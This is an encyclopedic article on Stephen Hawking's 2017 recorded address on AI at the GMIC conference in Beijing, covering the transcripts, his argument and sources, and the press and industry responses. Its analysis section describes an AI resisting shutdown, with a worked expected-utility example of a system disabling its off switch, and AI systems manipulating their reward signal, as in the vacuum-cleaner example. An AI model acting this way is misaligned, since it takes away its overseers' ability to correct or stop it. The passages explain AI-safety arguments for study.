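# Stephen Hawking's 2017 video address on AI to the GMIC conference in Beijing

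## The conference, the recording and the surviving texts

On 27 April 2017 the physicist Stephen Hawking opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) in Beijing, a yearly technology industry event, with a recorded address on artificial intelligence (AI) titled "Guiding AI to Benefit Humanity and the Environment". Hawking was 75, a Cambridge cosmologist whose book *A Brief History of Time* had made him one of the best-known scientists alive. Near the start, in the most quoted sentence of the address, he said that the rise of powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", in the wording of the transcript, Hawking's *霍金最新演讲* (2017) ("Hawking's latest speech"). He added that nobody yet knew which, and told the audience that they could influence the answer.

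Hawking's replies to eight questions followed the address. Four questions came from Kai-Fu Lee of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, Fu Sheng of the app maker Cheetah Mobile, Zhang Yaqin of the search company Baidu and the Stanford physicist Zhang Shoucheng. The interviewer asked one, users of the social network Weibo asked two, and the musician and investor Hu Haiquan sent the last.

### GMIC in 2017

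Great Wall Club (长城会), a Chinese company, runs GMIC. According to China Daily's *Science key to global internet conference* (2016), the company dates from 2008, had nearly 1,000 members in the mobile internet business, and held the first GMIC in 2009 to connect Chinese and Western companies. Foreign firms began to arrive in larger numbers in 2011, when the Chinese mobile internet market was growing by 43 percent a year. In 2014 Great Wall Club held the conference in Beijing, Tokyo, New Delhi and Silicon Valley, and it later added more cities. It planned nine stops for 2017, starting in Tel Aviv in March.

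At the launch in December 2016, the company's chief executive, Hao Yi, said science would be "one of the key words" of the coming year and promised to put well-known scientists in front of founders and investors. Hawking suited that programme well, as did the Beijing theme, 天工开悟, which Lee (2017) records in the published version of his conference speech. The phrase is a pun on 天工开物, the title of a famous Chinese encyclopedia of technology from 1637. The organisers replaced the last character, "things", with a homophone meaning "to awaken" or "to understand".

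On the opening day, Shao (2017) reported in *Day one of GMIC* that 40,000 attendees and 500 exhibitors were expected. Forecasts for trade fairs tend to be generous, but the previous year's exhibition drew about 25,000 visitors, according to NDTV (2016), so growth on that scale is believable.

The conference's subject had also changed. In 2016 it was still mobile technology and its spread from phones into clothing, cars and robots. A year later the main subject was AI "rather than the internet", according to CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster's English-language channel. Chinese companies were investing heavily in AI. Baidu alone had 1,300 people in its AI division, according to a South China Morning Post article reprinted by the NZ Herald (2017). In 2018 the organisers put AI in the conference's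 official theme, which Guo and Pan's *GMIC Beijing attracts AI-themed products* gives as "AI Genesis".

### Hawking's following in China

Hawking had been drawing crowds in China for more than thirty years. Pandaily's *Stephen Hawking’s three visits to China* (2018) describes his first trip, in 1985, when he lectured on black holes and the direction of time at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. Students filled a hall for 300 and stood in the aisles and doorway. In 2002, some 3,000 people attended his cosmology lecture in Hangzhou and applauded for five minutes, though many could not follow it. In 2006, he spoke for 45 minutes in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing. The Associated Press wrote then of his "near-superstar status" in the country, as Matthews (2016) recalls in *Stephen Hawking joins Weibo and gains millions of followers*.

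Hawking joined Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, on 12 April 2016. He had 1.3 million followers after eight hours, according to China Daily's *Stephen Hawking's Weibo attracts 1.3 million followers in 8 hours* (2016), and more than three million within two days, according to Pandaily. By his death in March 2018 he had more than 4.6 million, according to CGTN's *Stephen Hawking*. He posted in English and Chinese about cosmic phenomena and matters closer to his readers, such as the national college entrance examination. One of the first questions users asked him was whether aliens exist. Great Wall Club drew on this audience, which already wrote to him, when it included two questions from Weibo users in the Beijing session.

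### How Hawking made the address

Hawking had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. By 2017 it had left him paralysed and able to communicate only through a computer speech synthesiser. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Stephen Hawking’s Eternal Voice*, he wrote the whole of a lecture in advance, tried it out and polished it, and then sent the saved text to the synthesiser one sentence at a time. The Beijing address, like his other lectures, was therefore a written text before it was a speech.

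The earliest surviving copy of that text, Hawking's *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017) ("Professor Hawking's speech at GMIC Beijing 2017"), appeared on the website China.com on 30 April. According to its introduction, Great Wall Club's founder and chairman, who goes by the name Wen Chu, travelled to Britain with Hao Yi in early April to discuss AI and a "renaissance of science" with Hawking, and Hawking made the video address specially for the Beijing conference.

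One sentence in the address helps date it more closely. In a passage on nuclear weapons, Hawking says that United Nations negotiations on a ban "started last week". The United Nations had scheduled the first session for 27 to 31 March 2017 in New York, and Mizukawa (2017), in *U.N. talks on treaty to outlaw nuclear weapons begin in New York*, confirmed that the talks opened on Monday 27 March. Hawking must therefore have finished this passage in the week of 3 to 9 April, which fits the visit from Great Wall Club. This date applies to the final version but not to every paragraph in it, since he reused a good deal of older writing. He could have recorded the address during the visit or in the three weeks that followed.

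The address was almost certainly recorded in advance, although several news outlets gave the impression that Hawking appeared live. RT, for example, said he was "speaking via video link" in *Stephen Hawking warns humans could be ‘superseded’ by supercomputers* (2017). Computerworld's *Stephen Hawking*, a report from a later GMIC event in Sydney, describes the address as a video "originally filmed" for Beijing, and the Chinese introduction also suggests a recording. The remark that the nuclear talks had started last week is further evidence, because the talks opened on 27 March and the address was shown on 27 April.

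The confusion is understandable, because Hawking had given a live talk to a Chinese audience only a month earlier. On 24 March he appeared in Hong Kong as a hologram, beamed from his office in Cambridge, and took questions from the stage about life on other planets, technology in education and Brexit. Inquirer's *Stephen Hawking appears as hologram in Hong Kong* (2017) names the Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft as the organiser, and Great Wall Club had no part in the event. In the Beijing session an interviewer read out the questions and added one of their own, about which three books technology leaders should read. In that question the interviewer mentioned what "we" wish to promote at the GMIC conferences, so the interviewer was one of the organisers and may well have been one of the two visitors.

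### The transcripts and how far to trust them

Great Wall Club released the text in English and Chinese through its account on the messaging service WeChat. The China.com copy of 30 April fills fourteen web pages. On 5 May The Intellectual (知识分子), a science magazine founded by three Chinese scholars, republished the address and all eight answers with Great Wall Club's permission, together with the company's video of the talk. Both copies come from the same release, so their agreement does little to confirm that the text is accurate.

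The English is probably Hawking's own script, though, rather than a listener's transcript. A notice above Hawking's *BBC Reith Lecture* (2016) on his website warns that the text may contain incorrect spelling and punctuation, because these help the synthesiser with pronunciation and timing. The Beijing text has similar irregularities. Commas fall where a speaker would pause, even between a subject and its verb, and questions end in full stops ("Should they be banned."). On a later page of the China.com copy, Hawking writes of rules for the "yooss" of robots and of our daily "lyves". Both spellings would help a synthesiser, because the noun "use" ends in a different sound from the verb and "lives" has two pronunciations. The Intellectual corrects "yooss" in its copy but keeps "lyves".

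Other errors in the transcript look like the result of copying between file formats. In many places, spaces have shifted by a letter or two, so that "the security services" became "these curity services" and "these crises" became "the secrises". In the worst case, which changes the meaning, the transcript has "days topic outcomes" where Hawking asks whether dystopic outcomes are possible. The Chinese translator evidently worked from the garbled phrase.

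Computerworld's article is the best check on the surviving texts. GMIC held an event in Sydney on 5 and 6 December 2017, and SmartCompany listed Hawking among the speakers beforehand. The audience saw the Beijing video, which Computerworld quotes at length. The quotations match the transcript almost word for word over most of the address, from the opening lines to the passage on a new research centre in Cambridge. They also give "dystopic" correctly, which suggests that the reporter worked from the recording and not from the Chinese release. The differences between the quotations and the transcript are trivial, and at least one is a slip by Computerworld ("what are coming the decades will bring").

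News reports from April are less accurate. Shao omits the word "real" from Hawking's claim that there is "no real difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve. The South China Morning Post article quotes him as saying that humans "could be superseded by AI", but the transcript, CGTN and Computerworld all have "would". "Could" turns a forecast that matters to his argument into a possibility.

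Near the end, Hawking refers to what he said "just now about the importance of learning and education", but the transcript contains no such passage. Either someone cut the passage or, as seems more likely, Hawking kept the sentence from an earlier speech when he assembled this one. The address also expresses twice, in nearly the same words, the hope that AI might help undo the damage of industrialisation. Computerworld quotes both versions from the screening, so the repetition was in the recording itself. It appears to be left over from assembling the speech, and the reference to education could easily be too.

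The Intellectual's English transcript is the text to quote, with its spacing and spelling corrected, and Computerworld's quotations can settle doubtful wording. Computerworld doesn't quote the passages on nuclear weapons and the European Parliament, the closing lines or the eight answers. For those parts, the evidence for the transcript's accuracy is the signs that it came from a genuine script and the video that Great Wall Club released with it.

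### The technical terms

Hawking assumed that an audience of technologists would know several terms, most of which he used within a few sentences of each other.

A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A program that outplays every human at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. An *intelligence explosion* is one way a superintelligence might arise. If AI systems could improve their own design, each version would be better at making the next improvement, and their ability might rise very quickly. Hawking describes this process when he says that AI could "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate".

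*Loss of control* means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It could happen without an intelligence explosion, since a system that developed slowly could also end up beyond correction. The *control problem* is the engineering task of building a very capable AI system that reliably does what people want and stays correctable.

Hawking called two existing tools inadequate for this task. One was *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after some of them, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. A Go program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and after a very large number of games it plays well without being told which moves are good.

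A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each action, an agent with one multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. For an action *a* and outcomes *o*, the total is EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Hawking's example of a self-driving car in an emergency shows how the calculation works. The car must weigh an unlikely major accident against a much more probable minor one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major accident counts as −1,000 and a minor one as −10. Swerving brings a 1 percent chance of the major accident, for a total of −10. Braking brings a 50 percent chance of the minor one, for a total of −5, so the car brakes. If the designer had set the major accident at −400, swerving would total −4 and the car would swerve. The arithmetic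 is correct in both cases, but the result depends on the value a person chose for the major accident.

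## What Hawking argued, and where his text came from

Hawking's argument about the danger of AI is short, but he scattered its steps among passages on investment and research policy. In order, they are:

1. There is "no real difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can.
2. Computers can therefore, in theory, "emulate human intelligence, and exceed it".
3. An AI that matched or surpassed people "would take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster.
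4. People, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete.
5. AI "could develop a will of its own", and that will could conflict with ours.

Hawking concluded that nobody can know whether AI will help people without limit, push them aside, or leave them "conceivably destroyed". This is a claim about uncertainty, so it can hold even if every step of his argument is open to some doubt. He had signed an open letter accompanied by a paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which compares safety research to home insurance, worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. The paper also warns against confident dismissals. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gives the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who called atomic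 power "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The insurance argument justifies modest precautions. Anyone who wanted to halt AI development would need to show that the danger was fairly likely, and the individual steps matter more for showing that.

### Brains, computers and the soul

Hawking introduced the first step with "I believe" and gave evidence for it only in the question session. Fu Sheng asked whether the soul might exist in some quantum form or in a higher-dimensional space. Hawking replied that computers' wins at chess and Go show "no essential difference between the human brain and a computer", and added that his colleague Roger Penrose disagreed. He regarded the soul as a Christian idea tied to an afterlife, which he called "a fairy story".

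Wins at board games can't establish that there is no permanent difference between brains and computers. Chess and Go have fixed rules, a finite number of positions and a clear result, so nobody doubted that a program with unlimited time could play either game perfectly by checking every line of play. The surprise was that a machine could win at Go in practice, because the game seemed to depend on human intuition. This rules out one possible permanent difference, but there are others.

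Penrose, a mathematical physicist who had worked with Hawking on the theory of black holes, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer program could reproduce mathematical understanding. A program that proves theorems works from fixed axioms and mechanical rules, which together make up a formal system, F. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G(F) that is true but has no proof in F. A mathematician who follows the construction can see that G(F) is true, and so can do something the program cannot. The same reasoning works for every F, which is why Penrose ruled out all programs. He suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can simulate.

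The usual reply, made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam among others, is that Gödel's reasoning proves only the conditional statement that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that conditional too. To assert G(F) outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning. People also make mistakes, so the system that describes them may be inconsistent. Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that their settled methods are sound. He may be right about the methods, but his argument also requires mathematicians to know that the methods are sound in a way no program could match, and few logicians think he has shown that.

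Hawking's argument doesn't depend on his being right in this dispute. A machine could plan and engineer better than people without any special insight into Gödel's statements. If the brain does use unusual physics, engineers might also learn to build devices that use it.

The second step also has a gap. If brains and computers can achieve the same things, a computer could equal a person, but it doesn't follow that it could do better. That requires another premise, that engineers can make a computer bigger and faster, while a brain has to fit in a skull. *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, the University of Cambridge's account of a speech Hawking gave in October 2016, includes this premise in its background remarks, which mention the brain's "limited memory and slow biochemical processing speeds".

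### Self-improvement and a conflicting will

Hawking had described the third step more carefully in October 2015, writing "may" where he later said "would" in Beijing. He was answering readers' questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) collected the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking wrote that the point to watch for is when an AI "becomes better than humans at AI design". After that, "we may face an intelligence explosion", and machines might exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

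Improvement would speed up only if the AI's growing skill outweighed the growing difficulty of finding further gains, a condition Hawking didn't discuss. Gains tend to get harder because designers usually find the easy ones first. The research priorities document quotes a panel of specialists convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008–09, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research. Hawking cites the same panel in the address but leaves out its scepticism.

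The comparison with evolution in the fourth step is also weaker than it looks. For thousands of years people have become more capable through writing, institutions and tools, without waiting for their biology to change. Hawking looked forward to human minds "amplified by AI". A self-improving system would be competing with people who had other AI systems to help them, so the speed of evolution has little bearing on who would win.

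The biggest gap is in the fifth step, where Hawking gave no reason why an AI would develop a will in conflict with ours. Without a reason, the step sounds like the plot of a film. He gave one in the Reddit answers. A teacher of AI had complained that students always brought up *The Terminator*, when the real danger was software ruthlessly optimising a function that people had written. Hawking agreed that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants but will flood an anthill in the way.

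Another reader, a biologist, objected that living things compete for resources because evolution made them that way, and that an AI need not be like them. Hawking granted that a designed AI could have any goals at all. He then cited the researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goal was, because both would help it achieve that goal.

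Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system assigns a utility of 1 to finishing its task and 0 to everything else, and that it has a 90 percent chance of finishing if it keeps running. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off first, its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it can disable the switch, its expected utility is 0.9. Resisting shutdown therefore has the higher expected utility, even though the system has no fear of death or dislike of people.

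Russell, Dewey and Tegmark make the same argument in the research priorities document, but only about a system that selects "the actions that best allow it to complete a given task". Researchers might be able to design "corrigible" systems, which don't resist shutdown or correction, and the three thought that work on this looked tractable. The argument therefore shows that conflict with people is likely for one broad kind of design unless somebody takes care to prevent it, not that it is inevitable for any capable AI. This is a better argument than the one Hawking gave in Beijing, and he had already made most of it in public eighteen months earlier.

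### Benefits, dangers and remedies

Hawking called himself "at heart an optimist". He reasoned that since everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, more intelligence could bring benefits that nobody can predict. He thought that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable" and that AI might help undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature. His hopes and fears about AI both assume that intelligence confers great power over the world, so someone who doubts that AI could be powerful enough to threaten people should have similar doubts about its power to end disease.

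Poverty is a harder case, because more wealth may not reach the poor. On Reddit, Hawking had said that everyone could have "a life of luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth machines produced. Otherwise, he said, most people could end up "miserably poor", and he thought the trend was toward that outcome. In Beijing he warned that AI could "swiftly destroy millions of jobs" but didn't ask who would own the machines.

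Hawking divided his worries about AI into short-term and long-term ones. The short-term worries were about self-driving cars and drones, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the jobs that AI displaces. He asked whether governments should ban autonomous weapons, how a ban would define "autonomy", and who should answer for misuse or malfunction if there were no ban. His long-term worry was that humans could lose control to a superintelligence.

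He then turned to nuclear weapons. Nine countries held about 14,000 of them, he said, and the smoke from a nuclear war could bring on a small ice age, wreck the world's food supply and kill most people on Earth. He said scientists "bear a special responsibility" because they invented these weapons and discovered only later how terrible the effects would be. The point about responsibility suited his audience, many of whom ran or funded AI companies. The nuclear example is less encouraging as a precedent for treaties, because none of the nine nuclear powers took part in the United Nations talks that he praised. The dangers also differ in kind, because a nuclear weapon has no goals and doesn't resist the people who want to dismantle it.

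Hawking's remedies were international treaties, open letters to governments, better science education, and research that joins computer science with law, economics and philosophy. He also said that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" and work not only on AI's capability but also on its social benefit. The Chinese translation released with the English text is stronger, because it drops the "not only" and suggests that research should pause and shift its focus from capability to social benefit.

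### The older texts in the address

Most of the address comes from earlier texts, mainly the Cambridge speech of October 2016, a BBC interview from December 2014, the open letter of January 2015 and its research priorities document, and a spring 2017 letter from scientists, including Hawking, supporting the nuclear talks.

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks to human survival, drafted the 2015 letter. Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. More than 8,000 people signed the letter, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and warns of "potential pitfalls", but doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Popular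 Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* praised the letter and the document behind it as "remarkably even-handed" and criticised the alarming headlines about them.

| Passage in the Beijing address | Earlier text |
|---|---|
| Brains and computers; the win at Go; repairing industrial damage; a conflicting "will"; "either the best thing, or the worst" | Speech in Cambridge, October 2016 (University of Cambridge) |
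| "Primitive forms" of AI; self-redesign; slow evolution; humans "superseded" | BBC interview, December 2014 |
| Intelligent agents; the "virtuous cycle" of investment; ending disease and poverty | Open letter, January 2015 (Future of Life Institute) |
| Superintelligences that act against human wishes; "dystopic outcomes" | Research priorities document, January 2015 |
| Nuclear winter; the special responsibility of scientists | Scientists' letter on the nuclear talks, spring 2017 |

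Some of these texts draw on earlier writing. In May 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. The open letter reused that article's line about civilisation as a product of intelligence, and Hawking's Beijing address took it from the letter. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote the questions about "dystopic outcomes" in 2014 for a long-running study of AI at Stanford. The research priorities document credits him, but Hawking doesn't.

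The splicing matters most where it changes how much support Hawking seems to have. The open letter, which thousands of AI researchers endorsed, called for research. In the address, Hawking introduces it just after forecasting that humans "would be superseded", so a listener could easily suppose that the researchers had endorsed the forecast too. Hawking was speaking for himself when he made that forecast in the BBC interview, which the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) lists among the AI news of 2014.

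The BBC's article also explains an odd sentence in the address, where Hawking says "others" believe that humans can command technology "for a decently long time". The BBC had paired Hawking's warning with a reply from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who thought people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". In Beijing, Hawking answered Carpenter without naming him, saying he was "not so sure".

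In the passage on the open letter, Hawking repeats points made by two more people he doesn't name. He says the public needs to know that AI researchers "are seriously thinking about these concerns". Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who signed the letter, had said almost exactly this to *New Scientist* in January 2015. Hawking also says the letter was meant to make researchers pay more attention to safety, as another signatory, Bart Selman of Cornell, had told the press.

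One edit reversed the meaning. The signatories of the letter wrote that the field of AI had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and that the AAAI panel was part of a move beyond them. In the address, Hawking said that the panel had concentrated on neutral techniques.

Hawking had warned in the Cambridge speech that AI could bring autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many". The Beijing text keeps the part of that sentence about weapons but omits the part about oppression. The reason is unknown.

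### Reinforcement learning and utility functions

Hawking said that existing tools, "such as reinforcement learning, and simple utility functions, are inadequate" for controlling a superintelligence. The claim is based on the research priorities document, but his sentence doesn't appear there, and the original wording is more cautious.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use law as an example, saying that writing even the literal law into a utility function is "far beyond our current capabilities". They say the result would work badly anyway, because lawmakers rely on people to interpret the rules case by case. In the published version, they add that those people presumably share background values that an AI may lack.

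They expect something like Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A very capable system might "manipulate or directly control" its reward signal and neglect the task the reward was supposed to measure. They also describe a much simpler failure. If a designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, instead of asking for a clean floor, the robot can do best by emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again.

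These are predictions about future systems, and the three authors suggest ways around the problem. One is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches what people do and infers what they want, so nobody has to write the goal down. They thought this "may offer a viable approach". Hawking's "inadequate" is a fair description of the tools of 2015, but he leaves out these suggestions. An unsigned summary of the open letter that circulates online contains his sentence almost word for word, along with the remarks by Selman and Rossi. The two texts are clearly related, but we can't tell from the matching words which is older.

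### The European Parliament passage

Near the end, Hawking described a European Parliament report on robots. It proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, a "kill switch" in every robot, and possibly a legal status of "electronic personhood" for the most advanced machines. He said that "if" members voted in favour, the report would go to the European Commission, and the Commission would have three months to decide what to do.

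The full parliament had already adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123, about seven weeks before Hawking finished the text. His account fits the news from the month before the vote. Agence France-Presse reported in *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) that the legal affairs committee had approved the measure and that the full vote would come "probably in February". The report also quotes Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who led the campaign, saying that robotics affected "a growing number of areas of our daily lives". Hawking attributes nearly the same words to an unnamed "European Parliament spokesman".

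His remark that the world is "on the cusp of a new industrial robot revolution" closely matches a BBC News story from the same week, as summarised by Kirkpatrick (2017) in *MEPs vote on robots' legal status*. His description of the vote as pending seems to be old material that nobody updated, like his mention of earlier comments on education that he never made. This does little harm to his argument, though an audience in Beijing would have thought that Europe had yet to decide.

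### Lisbon and the posthumous book

Hawking reused the material on 6 November 2017, in a video for the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He again said that AI might help people, ignore them or destroy them, hoped that it would repair damage done by industry, and warned about the few oppressing the many. He also said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to prepare for, and avoid, the potential risks".

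Hawking died in March 2018, while working on *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*. His family and colleagues completed the book from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and it came out that October. The chapter on AI reuses much of the Beijing text, including the European Parliament passage. It also includes the Reddit answer about competence and the anthill, an explanation that the Beijing address left out.

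## How the Chinese audience and the press responded

### The eight questions

Nobody asked Hawking how to prevent a loss of control over AI. The questioners almost certainly wrote to him before hearing the address, because he needed time to compose his answers. But his views on AI were already well known, and most of the questioners still chose to ask about something else. Two of them, Zhang Yaqin and Zhang Shoucheng, had sat on an AI panel a month earlier at the Boao Forum, a yearly meeting of business and political leaders on the island of Hainan. The forum's summary, 博鳌亚洲论坛 (2017), lists as one of the main points that AI replacing humans still existed only in science-fiction films, but doesn't attribute this to any of the six panellists.

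Zhang Yaqin listed the ways people have described the universe, from simple observation through Newton and Einstein to data-driven computing and AI, and asked Hawking what comes next. Hawking said the next step was a quantum theory that unifies gravity with the other forces. He doubted that string theory was the answer, since almost its only prediction so far was that space-time has ten dimensions. Zhang Shoucheng asked what Hawking would write on the back of an envelope to tell aliens about humanity's highest achievements. Hawking chose Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fermat's Last Theorem, because aliens would understand those and might not understand art. When the interviewer asked him to recommend three books for technology leaders, he replied that they "should be writing books not reading them". He told a Weibo user that people should never give up and should try to understand as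 much as they can.

The other Weibo user asked what would drive the next great change, after stone tools, steam and electricity. Hawking named computer science, including AI and quantum computing, and added that "we must make sure we control AI not it us". This unprompted remark is the only reference to loss of control in his answers.

Hu Haiquan asked whether anything other than an outside catastrophe, such as an asteroid, could wipe people out before they learn to settle other star systems. Hawking listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water. He did not include AI, although he had said in the address that creating it could be the last event in the history of civilisation. The omission may mean little, because he seems to have been listing existing problems, which he described as solvable but unsolved.

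Lee asked the only question about the AI industry. He said that large internet companies hold huge amounts of data and can't discipline themselves, because the money at stake tempts them to violate their users' privacy, and that small companies without such data may fail to innovate. Hawking had often talked about restraining AI, but Lee said restraining people was much harder and asked what could be done about the companies.

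Hawking answered that, as he understood it, the companies used the data only for statistical purposes, but that "use of any personal information should be banned". He said it would also help to encrypt everything on the internet with quantum cryptography, using a code the companies could not break in a reasonable time, though the security services would object.

The encryption proposal doesn't solve Lee's problem. Quantum cryptography protects two parties from eavesdroppers by letting them share a secret key and detect whether anyone intercepts it. But when someone searches on Baidu, Baidu is one of the two parties and has to read the search to answer it. A ban on using personal information would go further, but training an AI system on people's records is a statistical use of personal information, and Hawking didn't say whether the ban would cover it. He also didn't address the small companies.

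Lee had a stake in the matter, since his firm backs start-ups that compete with the large companies. One of these start-ups was Face++, a facial recognition business. Lee told the conference the same day that it had collected 50 billion faces.

### Lee's speech and the panel

Lee spoke after Hawking, mostly about whether scientists should start companies. In the text published by his firm, 创新工场 (Sinovation Ventures), he predicts three stages for AI over the next fifteen years. Companies would first use the data they already had, then gather more through cameras and other sensors, and finally bring out driverless vehicles and robots.

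Lee went on to say that the future Hawking had just described was real. He said people did not know whether AI would have consciousness or emotions, control people, or improve itself, but they did know that they could build the applications. Lee conceded less than he seemed to, because he had just been describing the spread of automation, which is probably the future he called real, and he listed self-improvement, on which Hawking's forecast depended, as an unknown.

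He was much more certain about AI's effect on work. He said that a system with enough data will replace a person if it can make better decisions than they can towards a single measurable goal, and that most jobs are like this. He asked what would happen to the 50 percent who lost their jobs. Doctors might keep theirs by becoming the human face of a machine that made better diagnoses than they did.

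Lee then joined a panel with Zhang Yaqin and Zhang Hongjiang, a computer vision researcher who had run the software company Kingsoft. All three had worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which the panel's title compared to Whampoa, the academy that trained many of China's generals. When the moderator, Gao Xinxin, asked what the world would look like in 19 years, Lee said that he looked about ten years ahead and left the rest to Professor Hawking and other scholars. The transcript is in 活动家's *GMIC2017大会嘉宾演讲* (2017) ("Guest speeches at GMIC 2017").

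Loss of control did come up near the end, when Gao asked how people should prepare for machines taking over so many occupations. Lee replied that the world would always need people to manage AI, and that the best AI scientists had to make sure it did not get out of control. He thought that such work, together with jobs for experts, artists and people skilled with AI tools, might employ 10 to 20 percent of people. Most of the rest would have to move into services that depend on human warmth, such as guiding tourists or caring for the old.

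Zhang Hongjiang said that AI would help people, replace them and surpass them. Hawking had said much the same as a warning, but Zhang was explaining why AI was such a good business opportunity. He argued that China could lead the world in AI because it had so much data and talent. By his count, Chinese AI researchers, including those working abroad, had outnumbered American ones since 2014. China had led in mobile internet applications, he said, and with AI it could lead in the technology too.

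Zhang Yaqin expected digital and biological intelligence to merge, and saw no point in merely imitating the brain, since "we already have humans". He had recently told students at Stanford that the machine was learning and that they must learn faster or it would eliminate them. That may be sound career advice, but if Hawking was right about self-improving machines, people could not keep up with them for long.

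### Lee's article in June

Lee was blunter in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the *New York Times* in June 2017. He called the questions of whether AI would surpass human intelligence or control people interesting but "not pressing", and said they concerned situations that "may not arise for hundreds of years, if ever". He said there was no known path from the best existing tools to general AI.

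Lee defined general AI as "self-aware" programs that could reason with common sense, master several fields and feel emotions. But a system could be dangerous in the way Hawking feared without feeling anything. In a talk at the University of Hong Kong, Lee also said that the AI of the day had "absolutely no desire" to preserve its life, and that AlphaGo, Google's Go program, felt no joy when it beat the champion Ke Jie (HKU, 2017). That was a fair description of AlphaGo, but it doesn't answer Hawking's argument on Reddit, in which a machine protects itself to achieve its goal and needs no feelings to do so.

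Most of the article is about the economic effects of AI, where Lee went well beyond the address. He expected AI to destroy jobs without creating enough new ones, while the profits went to a few companies. He thought retraining would help only some people, asking "How many bartenders does a society really need?" He proposed taxing those companies heavily to pay for a basic income for people who trained for work or did voluntary service. The United States and China could afford this, he argued, because the profitable companies would be theirs. Other countries might have to become economic dependents of one of the two, accepting welfare payments in return for letting its companies keep profiting from their users.

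### What the newspapers made of it

Press reports differed on whether Hawking's hosts agreed with him. On the first day, Shao summarised the address and then moved on to the robots and virtual reality on show. The next day, CGTN followed its account of Hawking's warning with "But not everyone agrees" and turned to Lee. But Ma (2017), in China Daily's *Hawking highlights huge risks from AI*, wrote that other participants had echoed Hawking's views.

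Some of that agreement comes from Ma crediting Hawking's words to other people. Ma attributes to Lee the worry that machines could take over people's work and "destroy millions of jobs", in nearly the same words Hawking used. Ma also credits "experts" with the example of the self-driving car in an emergency, which comes from the address. Lee and Hawking did both worry about jobs, but they disagreed about superintelligence, and Ma leaves out Lee's doubts about it.

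Ma also opens with HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and says Hawking was worried about this kind of thing. Hawking had mentioned HAL in passing, as a joke about kill switches, and then said, "but that was fiction. We deal with fact."

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) treated the address as a geopolitical story. *Stephen Hawking's question to China* describes him as warning China "amid fierce global competition". Hawking never mentions China in the address, and he proposes international treaties and letters to governments in general. The competition was real, but the reporter was the one who connected it to the address. The full article, as reprinted by the NZ Herald, discloses that the e-commerce company Alibaba, one of the competitors, owned SCMP. It also cites an estimate by the bank UBS that AI could put up to 50 million jobs in Asia at risk within 15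 to 20 years.

*Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI*, an article on the technology news site ZDNet, calls the subject a "pet obsession" of Hawking and Elon Musk, but predicts that it will resonate more in China because of the country's rapid rise in AI research. It also cites a sceptic from outside the conference, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thought the serious risk was people misusing digital technology, not the appearance of some "ultra-intelligence".

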